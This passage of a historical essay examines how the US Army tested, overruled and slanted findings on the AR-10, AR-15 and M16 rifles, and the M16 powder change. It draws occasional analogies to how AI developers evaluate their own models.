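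Lieutenant Colonel Roy Rayle, the Armory's new head of research and development, asked his team whether to patch up the T44 or spend the remaining three months trying to win. They unanimously chose to try to win. Rayle hired a local machine shop, which hired the retired John Garand as a consultant. The team fixed the feeding problem, largely by coating the magazines with a dry lubricant. In Alaska the FAL lost power in the cold, and when its designer enlarged a gas port to compensate, more parts broke. The T44 came out ahead, and by November 1955 its malfunction rate was 1.4%, against 2.4% for the FAL.

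The Army was much less patient with the AR-10 than with the T44. The T44 survived a recommendation to abandon it and had years of further development, whereas ArmaLite had one round of repairs and a weekend to make new barrels. This difference could be unfair even if every test result was accurate, but it also has an innocent explanation. In 1953 the Army was still comparing candidates, but by 1957 it had been looking for a new rifle for more than a decade and had one that worked. A late entrant from any manufacturer would have had little time to fix its faults.

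When the Army asked Rayle to help convert the FAL's metric drawings to inches, he worried that people would see any mistake by the Armory as sabotage of a competitor's rifle, so he passed the work to private industry. The Army ran the main trials between the T44 and the FAL at Fort Benning and in Alaska, but the AR-10's decisive trial took place at the Armory.

The Armory had a lot to lose. Some members of Congress and parts of the military accused it of waste, and private gunmakers complained that it was taking their work. Small Arms Defense Journal argues that jobs and senior careers depended on the T44 and that this biased the staff's judgement. Gun Digest's *AR-15/M16* describes Frederick Carten, an influential official in the Ordnance Corps, as firmly opposed to weapons from commercial companies and to guns made of aluminium and plastic.

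Ordnance officers may also have held a grudge against ArmaLite. In March 1956 the Ordnance Corps offered to take over the AR-10's development and production and pay ArmaLite a royalty on each rifle. ArmaLite refused because it feared the Army would bury the design. American Rifleman cites Joseph Putnam Evans, who wrote a book about the rifle, as suggesting that this refusal helped turn the Corps against ArmaLite. But the offer also suggests that Ordnance officers saw some merit in the rifle at that point, unless they meant to bury it, as ArmaLite feared.

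All this gives the Armory a motive, but bias could not have cracked the liner. It could more easily have affected the testers' judgements about whether a burst barrel should still count against the rifle once ArmaLite had replaced it with a steel one, how long development would take, and which of the staff's remarks belonged in the report. Dorchester's story is about the last of these.

If this account is true, the supervisor suppressed a favourable opinion before it could become a finding. This is harder to detect than overruling, and in one respect worse, because Taylor could not weigh a sentence that never reached him. A Chief of Staff who rejects a recommendation has at least seen it, and others can later ask him why. Historians know of the tester's sentence only because a visitor happened to be looking over his shoulder. Any organisation that tests its own product or a rival's could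 suppress opinions in the same way, including AI developers that evaluate their own models.

However, the erasure probably made little difference to the Army's choice, because one enthusiastic line would hardly have outweighed a barrel that burst in a shooter's hands. It also did not hide the rifle's merits from senior officers. Wyman was impressed by the AR-10 despite the accident, and the AR-15, its smaller successor, began with his request.

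### What other testers found

Armies with no T44 to protect also tested the AR-10. The Dutch trial is the most useful check on the Armory's verdict, because the Dutch national interest favoured the AR-10. ArmaLite had licensed production to Artillerie-Inrichtingen, which the Dutch government partly owned. The company gave the Dutch Army twenty rifles. The rifles shot very accurately, but major parts broke, and the Army refused a request to swap in improved versions. The Army preferred the FAL. South Africa tested the AR-10 against the FAL, a Spanish rifle and a Swiss one. The FAL won again, and the AR-10 came second.

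The AR-10 also lost in West Germany, Austria, Italy and Finland. American Rifleman calls these defeats narrow and blames cost, quality control and, most often, politics. Foreign buyers may also have hesitated over an American rifle that the US Army had rejected. Their refusals are therefore weaker evidence against the rifle than the breakages in the Dutch trial, which match the Armory's findings.

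Portugal reached the opposite conclusion in 1960 and chose the AR-10 over the FAL and the German G3. Its paratroopers fought with the rifle in Africa and still preferred it to the G3 in the early 1970s, when spare parts were running out. Small Arms Defense Journal says Portugal eventually bought four or five thousand. American Rifleman gives an initial order of 1,555 and says a Dutch arms embargo prevented more. The smaller number fits better with the manufacturer's surviving records, which are incomplete but show only 5,864 rifles in all, including 2,508 for Sudan.

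Portugal bought a different rifle from the one the Armory tested, so its choice does not refute the Armory's findings. The Armory had tested two handmade prototypes with an aluminium barrel that Stoner himself distrusted. By the time Portugal bought the rifle, the manufacturer had dropped that barrel and the troublesome compensator and added a valve to regulate the gas. The Portuguese model also had a stronger bolt. The paratroopers' experience with it shows that Stoner's design could become a good military rifle.

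The Army tested the later version in the autumn of 1960 at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. In *A Test of Rifle, Caliber 7.62-mm, AR-10*, Moore (1960) reported that three rifles, picked at random from six, each fired 6,000 rounds in an endurance test, switching between single shots and automatic fire every hundred rounds. No parts broke. When the shooters held the rifles normally, the rifles malfunctioned about 0.22 times per hundred rounds.

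The rifles performed worse in bad conditions. After exposure to mud, one fired only five rounds and had thirteen stoppages, while another fired forty with one stoppage. In the rain test, water in the barrel raised the pressure so much that cartridge cases ruptured and damaged two rifles. Moore suspected the test stand had tilted the barrels upwards and let water collect. He thought only an exceptionally strong mechanism could have survived undamaged. Both rifles finished the test with replacement parts.

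These results suggest that the Armory was too pessimistic when it asked for at least five more years. The manufacturer had solved the worst problem, durability, in less than four, with a small company's resources and little help from the Army. But the solution added weight, which took away much of the rifle's original appeal. The AR-10 that Moore tested weighed 8.8 pounds without its magazine, two pounds more than the figure Time had printed and slightly more than Time's figure for the T44.

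Moore's results also help explain the erased compliment. A tester in 1956 could sincerely have called the AR-10 the best lightweight automatic rifle he had tried and still not have thought it fit to issue. Lying down and firing single shots at a man-sized silhouette 100 yards away, Moore's riflemen averaged 49 hits from about 58 shots in a minute. On automatic, they averaged only 21 hits from about 97 shots. Moore fired no other rifle for comparison, so the AR-10 may have been better than its rivals at automatic fire.

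## The AR-15 trials, 1958–63

In 1958 and 1959 three Army tests favoured the AR-15, a light rifle of about .22 calibre, but two successive Chiefs of Staff kept the M14 and its .30 cartridge. By 1963 the Army was buying AR-15s. New evidence had arrived from Vietnam by then, but the bigger change was that people outside the Army now supported the rifle and could act on the test results.

### The distances at which soldiers shoot

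The case for a smaller rifle began with *Operational Requirements for an Infantry Hand Weapon* (Hitchman, Forbush and Blakemore, 1952), a study of how far away soldiers' targets are. It came from the Operations Research Office, a Johns Hopkins University group under contract to the Army. The Army had designed the M1 to disable a clothed man at 1,200 yards, but of 602 men asked about using it in Korea, 87% said that in daytime attacks they did nearly all their shooting at targets within 300 yards. A separate study of 109 bullet wounds among Turkish troops there put the average range at just over 100 yards. The team also used maps to measure, some 18,000 times, how far a man lying down could see a standing man before a hill, a wood or a house got in the way. The distance was under 300 yards in 70% of the measurements.

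Thirty-two soldiers then fired M1s at man-shaped targets, with a large screen behind the targets to record misses. Half the soldiers held the Army's top shooting grade and half its lowest qualifying grade. Both groups shot well at 100 yards and much worse beyond that, and at 300 yards even the top-graded soldiers shot poorly. Hitchman and colleagues concluded that a smaller bullet would save weight without losing wounding power at the ranges that mattered.

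But their study supports only half the case for the AR-15. They wanted a weapon that would fire several small bullets at once, or in a very fast burst, spread in a controlled pattern so that one might hit despite bad aim. They also suggested poisoning the bullets. They called existing automatic hand weapons valueless for hitting separate, man-sized targets, and they considered only aimed fire, not covering fire to keep an enemy's head down.

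### The Infantry Board's test of 1958

In 1957 General Wyman of Continental Army Command asked Stoner and other gunmakers for a rifle weighing no more than six pounds loaded. It had to fire automatically, kill as well as the M1 out to 500 yards, and pierce a steel helmet at that distance. Stoner responded by scaling down his AR-10.

In January 1958, before testing had begun, Wyman wrote to General Taylor, the Chief of Staff, that he was "almost certain" the new small rifles would prove better than the M14. He advised Taylor not to oversell the M14 to Congress, because a public commitment might stop the Army from adopting a better rifle. The letter, which the 1968 U.S. Army panel printed, shows that the AR-15 had a powerful supporter inside the Army from the start.

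The Infantry Board compared prototype AR-15s with production M14s at Fort Benning. These are some of the results in the U.S. Army Infantry Board's *Report of Project Nr 2787* (1958):

| Measure | M14 | AR-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight without magazine | 8.34 lb | 5.32 lb |
| Cartridges in a 22.39-pound load of rifle and ammunition | 220 | 649 |
| Hits on ten targets at 50–350 yards, single shots | 62% | 61% |
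| Time needed to engage those targets | about 40 seconds | 20–25 seconds |
| Malfunctions per 100 rounds on the obstacle course, single shots | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| Firing points completed per start, single shots | 23 | 41 |
| Firing points completed per start, automatic | 32 | 28 |

The obstacle course had six lanes of wire, ditches and shell holes, each harder than the last, and each rifle stayed on it until eight rounds out of ten malfunctioned. The AR-15 was much more reliable than the M14 with single shots. On automatic it still malfunctioned less often, but by a smaller margin, and the M14 got slightly further along the course. Individual rifles varied enough that the best M14, with 8.1 malfunctions per hundred single shots, did better than the worst AR-15, with 11.7. The averages are rough because the trial used only four rifles of each type.

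The AR-15 had faults of its own. Its bullets penetrated less than the M14's and tended to break up in brush or sand, and its muzzle flash was brighter. Cartridges often failed to feed, which the testers blamed mainly on a steep ramp and a sticking buffer. The safety catch could slip when a soldier crawled under wire, and the trigger needed a pull of nearly ten pounds.

The Infantry Board recommended that the Army consider the AR-15 a potential replacement for the M14. It asked for better ammunition and for eight corrected rifles to use in a further trial. The Board strongly supported continuing work on the rifle, but it stopped well short of advising the Army to re-equip the infantry.

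The Arctic Test Board made the same recommendation in early 1959, according to the U.S. Army panel. Its test results may have been more mixed than the recommendation suggests. In 2018, Iannamico published extracts in Small Arms Review from a secret 1962 Army comparison of the two rifles, which included a denial of earlier reports that the AR-15 performed badly in the cold.

### Two Chiefs of Staff keep the .30 round

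Late in 1958 a group of generals, the Powell Board, reviewed the rifle programme and tried to reconcile the two camps. They favoured small, fast bullets but wanted the Army to drop the AR-15's round, by then called .223. They proposed speeding up development of an AR-15-type rifle in .258, which they estimated to be the best small calibre. The new rifle would replace the M14 for ordinary riflemen, and the M14 would serve as the squad's automatic rifle. The U.S. Army panel could not find the Powell report and relied on an undated Army background paper from about 1963, so the generals' reasons are unknown.

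The Powell Board may have proposed the .258 in good faith to answer the complaint about penetration, but nobody had yet tested such a rifle, and waiting for one would have delayed the decision for years. Still, the board wanted most riflemen to carry a caliber well below .30, and Taylor refused even that. In January 1959 he decided to keep the .30 round that the United States shared with its NATO allies. He overruled the Powell Board and, unless the Infantry Board's report had failed to reach him, the testers as well.

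By the U.S. Army panel's account, the arguments that persuaded Taylor were mostly the ones about cost, factories and existing stocks that Ordnance officers had used before MacArthur's refusal in 1932. They were weaker this time because the M14 was not yet in full production, so changing course would cost about as little as it ever would, and the Infantry Board was asking for only eight rifles. Reversing himself would still have been awkward, because the Army had announced the M14 only twenty months earlier and was defending it before Congress, the trap Wyman had warned him about.

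The most elaborate test was still under way when Taylor made his decision. Wyman had arranged it to find out how the new rifles would change the infantry squad. Squads of five, seven, nine and eleven men attacked by day and defended by day and night at Hunter Liggett in California from December 1958 to March 1959. They used M14s, AR-15s or a similar light rifle from Winchester. The combined weight of rifle and ammunition was the same for each type of rifle, so the men with light rifles had far more cartridges.

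According to the U.S. Army panel, the experimenters reported on 17 April 1959 that five to seven men with AR-15s were as effective as ten with M14s. The website Forgotten Weapons puts the M14 squad at eleven men, which is probably right, since none of the squads it lists had ten. Readers discussing the report on the site pointed out that the experimenters had assumed hits from all the bullets were equally deadly. The experiment therefore did not address the main military objection to the small bullet. The readers also noted that the squads had no machine gun, though real squads would usually fight alongside one.

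Taylor cannot have overruled this result, because it did not exist when he decided. His successor, General Lyman Lemnitzer, confirmed in September 1959, five months after the report, that the Army would keep the .30 round, and the Army stopped developing small-calibre rifles for the time being. (The panel attributes this decision to General Earle Wheeler, but he became Chief of Staff only in 1962.) This is the clearest overruling among the Army's decisions about the AR-15, because the field results were available and two test boards had asked the Army to develop the rifle further.

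### The allies nobody seems to have asked

Unlike MacArthur, the Army's leaders now had to consider allies. For a decade after the NATO countries agreed on a standard .30 cartridge in 1953, they cited the agreement whenever somebody proposed the AR-15. In January 1963 the Chief of Staff still wrote that taking a .223 rifle to Europe without consulting the allies would be "an outright violation" of the agreement.

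In 1968 the U.S. Army panel found no evidence that anyone had raised the .223 round with the allies, either at the time of the 1958 tests or during the later evaluation. It concluded that the United States may not have known what the allies thought. In April 1967 Britain had proposed that NATO study the round as an additional standard, and every country had voted in favour.

The panel searched military and contractors' files, so it could have missed a conversation between diplomats. The 1967 vote was also only for a study, and by then American troops were already fighting with the rifle. It is hard to guess how the allies would have reacted in 1959. Iannamico notes that several of them had wanted a smaller, medium-range round before the Americans insisted on the .30. They might have been pleased that the Americans had changed their minds, or furious. But an objection that depends on what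 other people will accept is easy to check by asking them, and the Army's leaders relied on this one for years, apparently without asking the allies.

### Other buyers and other testers

The Air Force guarded its bases with old carbines and had no M14 programme to protect. After the 1958 tests its Vice Chief of Staff, General Curtis LeMay, agreed to try the AR-15 but said he could not force a purchase over the Army's objections. He changed his mind after a demonstration in July 1960. Air Force tests found the AR-15 better than any other known military rifle in nearly every respect, according to an Air Staff history that the U.S. Army panel summarised. That history is hardly neutral, but it records the Air Force's defeats in detail.

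LeMay's staff planned to buy about 80,000 rifles for less than $2 million a year. The Air Force could normally spend that much without seeking approval, but this time the Defense Department withheld the money. In August 1961 the Deputy Secretary of Defense turned the purchase down, mainly because he would have had to justify another new rifle to Congress when the Army already had one. A House subcommittee then withheld approval of a smaller order after a hearing at which the rifle came up seven minutes before closing time. In December LeMay, by then Chief of Staff of the Air Force, urged President Kennedy to give AR-15s to South Vietnamese troops, but Kennedy chose carbines instead.

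LeMay kept asking for the rifles, and Congress approved the first 8,500 in May 1962, after a firing demonstration at an Air Force base impressed the subcommittee's chairman and the Deputy Secretary. The Air Force had test results to answer its critics, but the chairman seems to have changed his mind because of the demonstration.

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) became interested in the rifle separately, through a programme to equip South Vietnamese forces. *How the AR-15 became the M-16* (Reed, Van Atta and Deitchman, 1990), a history commissioned by ARPA's successor, reports that small Vietnamese soldiers struggled with the weight and recoil of the M1. Colt had bought the rights to the AR-15, and Bobby MacDonald, a salesman working with the company, urged ARPA to try it. MacDonald stood to receive a finder's fee of $250,000 plus 1% of the price of every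 rifle sold. ARPA tried ten rifles in Saigon in 1961. That December Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, approved a thousand more for a combat trial.

The soldiers and their American advisers much preferred the AR-15, and in August 1962 ARPA's staff recommended it for the Vietnamese forces. In the extract that Iannamico prints, the staff also reported that one hit took off an arm, that a wound in the buttocks killed a man in five minutes, and that every confirmed casualty died, even those hit in the limbs.

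These claims deserve little weight. The sample was forty enemy casualties at ranges of 15 to 250 yards. The testers confirmed hits by recovering and examining bodies, so they would not have counted a man who was shot in the arm and escaped. There is also no sign that they compared these wounds with M14 wounds at the same distances. The soldiers' preference for a lighter rifle is much better evidence, but they were comparing it with the M1, the carbine and the Thompson submachine gun, while the Army's dispute was about the M14.

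In September 1962 the office of Charles Hitch, the Defense Department's Comptroller, compared the AR-15 with the M14. Hitch's analysts found the AR-15 "decidedly superior" in many respects and the M14 superior in none. They also thought the AR-15 was cheaper, and rated the M14 below the Soviet AK-47 and, with less confidence, below the older M1. They overstated the case against the M14, which the Infantry Board had found in 1958 to penetrate better and produce less muzzle flash than the AR-15.

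The analysts were not fully independent of ARPA either. They relied partly on its Vietnam report, and according to a history of the rifle that Reed and colleagues quote, ARPA staff introduced MacDonald to them and a demonstration followed. Because the three favourable reports share a source and a salesman, they are weaker evidence than three separate reports would be. But the Comptroller had opposed the Air Force's purchase a year earlier, so his office did not start out in favour of the rifle.

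By then the cost argument favoured the AR-15. In the secret comparison of 1962, an AR-15 cost an estimated $101 in an order of 50,000, and an M14 cost $114. A thousand rounds cost $67 for the AR-15 and $90 for the M14. The saving on ammunition mattered more, because over its life an M14 fired ammunition worth several times its own price. Taylor had heard that a new calibre would be too expensive. Three years later, analysts who counted future spending and gave less weight to what the Army already owned reached the opposite conclusion.

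### McNamara's question and the Army's answer

On 12 October 1962 McNamara wrote to the Secretary of the Army. He asked how effective the Army thought the M14, the AR-15 and the AK-47 were, why it thought so, and what it proposed to do if the AR-15 or the AK-47 turned out better than the M14. The last question was the most important because the Army now had to say in advance how it would act on an unwelcome result, and could no longer simply file it. In November the White House asked for answers too.

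The Army tested all three rifles over the winter. In the Chief of Staff's review of 14 January 1963, the M14 did better in penetration, night firing and reliability, and the AR-15 in automatic fire and ease of carrying. The AR-15's reliability and night firing were unsatisfactory but easy to correct. The M14 needed modifying to be acceptable as an automatic rifle.

He recommended buying 50,000 to 100,000 AR-15s for airborne, air assault and special forces units, and cutting M14 purchases to make room. The rest of the infantry would keep the M14 while the Army worked on a weapon that fired small darts and might replace both rifles. McNamara and the Secretary of the Army agreed. Reed and colleagues record that McNamara also ended M14 production after that financial year.

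Before the tests finished, the Secretary of the Army, Cyrus Vance, ordered the Inspector General to find out whether they were fair. Reed and colleagues say that rumours of bias prompted the inquiry and that the Inspector General found bias. According to the U.S. Army panel's more precise account, he found that the instructions, the conditions, the firing and the recording of data were all fair. At the Infantry School and the Infantry Board, however, staff analysed some results subjectively and mixed personal observations into the analysis when they wrote it up, and both the analysis and the write-ups tended to favour the M14. Some staff members' liking for the M14 may have influenced their work. The two higher commands that reported to the Chief of Staff had noticed and discounted the doubtful material.

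An inspector who had watched only the firing would therefore have approved the whole evaluation. The staff who had conducted the firing honestly introduced the slant afterwards, when they interpreted the results and wrote them up. Officers at the next level up, who could compare the reports with the data, corrected it. If the Infantry Board had reported directly to the Chief of Staff, he might have followed its advice without knowing it was slanted.

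The finding also doesn't show that the AR-15 was reliable. If the firing was fair, the stoppages behind its poor reliability rating were probably real, even if the analysts counted them harshly. In 1958 the AR-15 had jammed less than half as often as the M14 when firing single shots, but the M14 had since been in full production for three years and may have improved.

### Tradition or commitment

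McNaugher, a RAND researcher, attributed the Army's resistance to its tradition of marksmanship, first in *Marksmanship, McNamara and the M16 rifle* (RAND, 1979) and later in a book. He argued that a rifle that gave up range for lightness and volume of fire challenged the Army's idea of the infantryman's role. *The M-16* (Durham, 2021), an Army thesis, cites his contrast with the British and French, who doubted that soldiers could aim well in battle and trained them to fire as a group. The US Army was practising at up to 1,200 yards by 1879, and one captain called target practice a religion.

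The U.S. Army's *Marksmanship* (1962), a pamphlet issued that February, is good evidence for McNaugher's argument. It opens by admitting that the mid-1950s had been hard on the Army's pride. Official studies had shown that many soldiers in the Second World War and Korea never fired, and that those who did often missed. The pamphlet argues for more shooting practice and more competitions in response, whereas Hitchman's team had taken similar facts as a reason to change the weapon.

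Tradition does not explain the order of events well, however, and Durham faults McNaugher's book for leaving out key dates and sometimes telling events out of sequence. If devotion to long-range shooting explained the resistance, infantry officers should have led it from the beginning, but the Infantry Board recommended small, fast bullets in 1955 and the AR-15 itself in 1958. Wyman sponsored the rifle, and the Powell Board's generals accepted the principle behind it. The Infantry Board's staff leaned towards the M14 only in 1962, when the Army had been making it in quantity for three years.

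That pattern fits commitment to the M14 better than inherited belief. As the Army moved from selecting the rifle to issuing it, more people had reason to want the choice to be right, including some who had once reported fairly on its rival. Ordnance officers had a further reason. Durham, drawing on the historian Edward Ezell, describes a department that cared more about producing proven designs efficiently than about inventing new ones. Tradition probably helped by making the long-range argument sound respectable, but it is less likely to have decided the matter alone.

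Some of the resistance was sensible. A cautious officer in 1959 could point out that the bullet broke up in brush, that there were only a handful of test rifles, and that a field experiment rested on the assumption that the bullet was deadly. Those were good reasons for the further trial that the Infantry Board wanted, but not for stopping work on small calibres altogether.

### How the finding prevailed

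The favourable results of 1958 and 1959 had no effect while the Army's Chief of Staff was the only decision-maker. They began to matter when LeMay, who had his own budget and testers, wanted the rifle for a different job, and when ARPA could buy a thousand without asking the Army to give up anything. Those purchases kept the AR-15 in production and created a record that McNamara's analysts could use, and McNamara had the authority to demand an answer. Kern argues that the Army would not have changed without this clash between organisations, and the two refusals of 1959 support his argument.

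The route from the Infantry Board's report to McNamara's decision took nearly five years and depended on luck. It needed a stubborn Air Force general and a salesman on commission, who would both have been just as persistent if the rifle had been bad. An outside authority that can rescue a sound finding can also push through an unsound one in the same way. A HistoryNet review of a later book on the rifle, by two retired Army officers, lists among its villains both the Army's long-range marksmen and McNamara's analysts, who knew little about soldiering and overrode anyone who objected.

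McNamara's victory was also incomplete. The Army planned a single purchase of about 85,000 rifles for itself. It made the AR-15, renamed the M16, its standard rifle only in 1967, after the war in Vietnam had grown and the dart-firing weapon was still not ready. ARPA had wanted the AR-15 for South Vietnamese soldiers, who waited nearly six years for it.

In March 1963 McNamara put the Army in charge of buying the rifle for all the services and ordered it to make only the changes that were absolutely necessary. He had overruled the Army's leaders on the choice of weapon, but he still needed their organisation to carry out his decision, and within a few years the rifle was jamming in combat.

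## The M16's change of gunpowder, 1963–67

In 1964 the Army approved a new gunpowder for the M16 that made the rifle fire faster than its specification allowed. Tests confirmed the problem, but Colt kept delivering rifles and the Army kept issuing the new ammunition. By late 1966 soldiers in Vietnam were reporting many jams. This is the only one of the rifle cases in which the findings were warnings against going ahead, as most AI safety findings are.

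### How powder can jam a rifle

An M16 uses gas from each shot to load the next cartridge. Some of the gas behind the bullet escapes through a small hole in the barrel, called the port, and runs back through a tube to the bolt carrier, the sliding part that holds the bolt. The gas drives the carrier backwards, and the bolt pulls out the empty case. A spring then pushes the carrier forward to load the new cartridge.

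Two powders can give a bullet the same speed but push the rifle's bolt carrier with different force, because the push depends on the pressure at the gas port. The rifle's first ammunition used IMR, a Du Pont powder with tiny tubular grains. Olin Mathieson's ball powder, which has roughly round grains, replaced it. In February 1966 Frankford Arsenal, an Army ammunition laboratory, reported that ball powder produced less pressure in the chamber but more at the gas port.

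The harder push made the rifle fire faster. The specified limit was 850 rounds a minute, or about 71 thousandths of a second per cycle. In Army tests, M16s approached 960 rounds a minute, which shortens the cycle to about 63 thousandths. A carrier moving that fast can pass the magazine before the spring has lifted the next cartridge. It can also bounce as it closes, so that the firing pin strikes too lightly to fire the round.

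Residue causes jams in other ways. The gas carries soot straight into the mechanism, where it adds friction and can clog the firing pin's channel. Dirt in the chamber can hold an empty case so tightly that the bolt cannot pull it out. Soldiers could clear most stoppages quickly, but they might have to push out a stuck case with a cleaning rod.

### Choosing the powder

The ammunition specification required a bullet speed of about 3,250 feet per second and an average chamber pressure of at most 52,000 pounds per square inch. Remington accepted both figures for an order of 600,000 rounds in 1963. But the Army wanted 150 million rounds the next year, and Du Pont said it could not make powder that met both requirements. Colonel Yount, who managed the rifle programme, suspected that the small order had used the best powder from several batches.

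In June 1963 the Technical Coordinating Committee, which Yount chaired and which represented all the services, had considered accepting a slower bullet and unanimously rejected the idea. In March 1964 the cartridge makers pressed for a decision. Olin Mathieson could start loading ball powder immediately, but Du Pont needed eight weeks to supply its new alternative.

The Army tested the candidate powders from 17 March to 10 April and approved both ball powder and the new Du Pont powder. According to the U.S. Army panel of 1968, the testers never measured the rifle's rate of fire with each powder. A Colt representative had told the committee on 24 or 25 March, with two weeks of testing left, that ball powder pushed the rate above the limit.

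Strictly speaking, nobody overruled a test finding, because the testers had not advised against ball powder. Their test had left out the measurement needed to check Colt's warning.

### Waivers and acceptance tests

Colt began large-scale production in March 1964. In April and May it asked permission to deliver rifles that fired at up to 900 rounds a minute, 50 more than the existing limit, and in June it received a waiver. The higher limit might have been harmless, but the panel found no test evidence to support the committee's approval of it. Under the waiver, a rifle firing at 890 rounds a minute passed inspection, so there was no failed test to overrule.

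The choice of ammunition for the factory tests hid more of the problem. Colt test-fired every rifle, and one from each production lot had to fire 6,000 rounds. Until the new buffer arrived in December 1966, Colt used only IMR ammunition for these tests, and the Army reserved supplies of it for them. In Vietnam, about 89 million of the roughly 99 million rounds used up to September 1966 contained ball powder.

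The Army knew that the difference mattered. Colt's officials told it that more than half the rifles would fail the test for rate of fire if they had to pass with both powders. Colt had a reasonable case for using IMR, since the rifle had been developed with that powder and the Army had approved the other. But a rifle could then pass its acceptance test without anyone knowing whether it would work with the ammunition that soldiers would fire. (An AI developer would repeat the mistake if it evaluated one version of a model and released another.)

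Yount thought that poor quality control in making the rifles caused the high rates of fire. Firing the same rifles with both powders would have tested that idea, but Frankford Arsenal did not report such a comparison until January 1966.

### Urgent orders for Vietnam

The Army had planned to buy only 85,000 M16s. In July 1965 the American commander in Vietnam requested the rifle for his troops, and on 6 December he asked for 170,000 for American, South Korean and South Vietnamese forces. The Army awarded a contract for 100,000 the next day, according to its *Review and Analysis of M16 Rifle Training* (1968).

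At that point the Army's schools and training centres had 604 M16s. The review found no evidence that anyone had prepared training plans between July and December, or that the officers responsible for training knew the rifle might go to all the combat battalions. Headquarters in the Pacific wrote that the M16 posed "no training or maintenance problems" but recommended four days of instruction. Rifles, ammunition and time were short, so the Army settled on an eight-hour course for replacement soldiers. The course did not require them to adjust their sights or fire on automatic.

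Meanwhile, evidence about the powder was accumulating. In a large comparison of small arms in 1965–66, the M16 had about 11 stoppages per thousand rounds, while a nearly identical Colt automatic rifle had three. The automatic rifle had a new, heavier buffer, the part behind the carrier that cushions its backward movement. The added weight slowed the carrier, and sliding weights inside the buffer reduced the bounce. The size of the difference is uncertain because one faulty M16 made up half the sample in four of the nine tests under harsh conditions.

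Frankford Arsenal ran a more informative comparison, firing 12,000 rounds through each of six rifles. Ball powder gave a higher rate of fire and more malfunctions than the newer Du Pont powder. Above 850 rounds a minute, the bolt was much more likely to fail to stay open after the last shot, so the limit that the committee had waived without evidence did matter. In February 1966 a test at Lackland Air Force Base confirmed that ball powder raised the rate of fire and that malfunctions were more common at high rates. Colt's earlier tests had given similar results.

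Deliveries continued while the Army worked on a remedy. Colt proposed the new buffer for the M16 in January 1966. Springfield Armory finished testing it in May, Yount approved it in July, and the first rifles fitted with it came off the production line in December. The Army did not begin its most thorough test of the new buffer until September 1967, more than a year after approving it. In a survey in Vietnam early in 1968, 16% of the men questioned still had the old buffer.

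To act fully on the findings, the Army would have had to reject more than half of Colt's rifles or replace the ammunition of troops already in combat. The panel argued that the M16's firepower had helped units to repel attacks despite its malfunctions, so sending the rifle may have been defensible. But that does not explain why the Army kept testing it with the wrong ammunition. Factory tests with ball powder would have shown how many rifles urgently needed the buffer.

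### The Ichord inquiry

In October 1966 the Army's command in Vietnam asked for technical help. The team that came blamed poor cleaning, wrong lubrication and worn parts. It found rifles dripping with oil, bolts caked with carbon, and magazines holding 21 rounds instead of 20. But the team's leader came from Yount's office, which had approved the powder, so he had a reason to prefer explanations in which soldiers were at fault.

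In May 1967 the House Armed Services Committee appointed a subcommittee under Richard Ichord, a Democrat from Missouri, to investigate the M16. Its members visited Vietnam in June. Officers who travelled with them reported that at least half the men interviewed had experienced serious malfunctions, mostly stuck cartridge cases, and that about half would have preferred the M14. TIME's *Powder Pains*, published that year, called the powder the underlying cause of the trouble. It reported that the Defense Department had ordered changes to all the services' M16s, including about 135,000 in Vietnam.

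The House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967) appeared on 19 October. The Army's 1968 panel answered it point by point:

| Subcommittee's finding | Army panel's reply |
|---|---|
| Ball powder was the major contributor to malfunctions in Vietnam | Disagreed: true of the number of malfunctions, but not of the most serious kind |
| Test data did not support the change of powder | Disagreed "as stated", but found no record of adequate testing |
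| Army officials knew of the effect on rate of fire from March 1964 and kept accepting rifles | Agreed |
| Officials up to an Assistant Secretary of Defense knowingly accepted rifles that would not pass the approved test | Agreed |
| Failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence" | Disagreed: no evidence of wilful negligence |
| Bias in the Army's development and testing agencies kept objective information from senior officials | Agreed |

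The admissions are credible because the Army was judging itself and had reason to dispute them. Its denials are less convincing. The panel rejected the wording of the finding on the change of powder but conceded its substance. It answered the charge of negligence by denying intent, but people can be negligent without meaning to be. It also cited corrective orders that senior officers had given in 1966, but those came more than two years after Colt's warning.

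### What made the rifles jam

The strongest evidence against ball powder concerns the less serious stoppages. Failures to fire rose sharply after the Army adopted it and fell again with the new buffer, as expected if the carrier had been bouncing. But in the panel's figures, stuck cases became less common after the switch to ball powder, perhaps because the stronger push helped to pull them out. The panel warned that its data came from tests run under very different conditions, so the trend is only suggestive.

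The original mistake was to change the powder without checking that it suited the rifle. Ball powder was not simply the worse product. By January 1968 the Army had adapted the rifle to ball powder, and in a test in Panama that month, rifles with the new buffer malfunctioned with Du Pont's latest powder, which gave the bolt carrier less energy. The Defense Department stopped loading ordinary cartridges with that powder.

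Corroded chambers explain the stuck cases better. An inspection found about 65% of the Marine Corps' M16s unserviceable because of pitting, which makes the chamber grip the cartridge case. Chrome plating resists corrosion, but Colt did not propose it for the chamber until April 1967. The Army approved the change in May without running its own test. It had sent twelve rifles with plated chambers to Vietnam for a trial, but its technicians could find only two and learned nothing useful.

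Later evidence supports plating the chamber. In Colt's factory tests, failures to extract the case fell to zero in early 1968. *Final Report on Product Improvement Test of Submachine Gun 5.56mm, XM177E2*, from the Army's testing command (USATECOM), found that plated chambers also reduced extraction failures in a short version of the M16. In the same test, ball powder caused worse fouling than Du Pont's powder. The 1968 panel agreed that ball powder left more visible dirt and found no evidence to refute the claim that the extra dirt increased the failure rate. In the Panama test, rifles with plated chambers failed to fire more often with ball powder because carbon had built up around the firing pin.

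Poor cleaning made matters worse. The rifle's designer and Air Force marksmen had asked for a chamber brush by June 1963, but the Army did not award a contract for one until May 1966. Even in early 1968, 24% of the men surveyed in Vietnam had received no M16 training before they arrived, and 23% were oiling their ammunition, against instructions.

The 1st Cavalry Division received its M16s in the summer of 1965, before leaving for Vietnam, and in late 1966 it reported no trouble with them. If it was using the same ammunition as other units, experience and care could prevent many of the jams. But the division was reporting on itself, and pride may have influenced what it said. Its account also doesn't excuse the Army for sending the rifle to other units without enough training or cleaning brushes.

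Ball powder probably caused many of the stoppages, while corrosion and neglect caused most of the stuck cartridge cases. The brass in the cases may have contributed too. Frankford Arsenal warned in 1964 that case hardness affected how the rifle worked, but the Army set no hardness standard for M16 ammunition, although it had one for the M14's.

### Hostility, haste or neglect

*M-16 a bureaucratic horror story* describes the early rifle as a brilliant technical success that bureaucratic pressures perverted. Some evidence suggests that the Army resented a weapon it had not designed. In November 1964 a senior Defense Department official complained that the Army had a closed mind about another group of weapons designed by Stoner. The Army's head of research conceded that prejudice against outside inventions was a real problem, but denied that it explained the Army's decisions.

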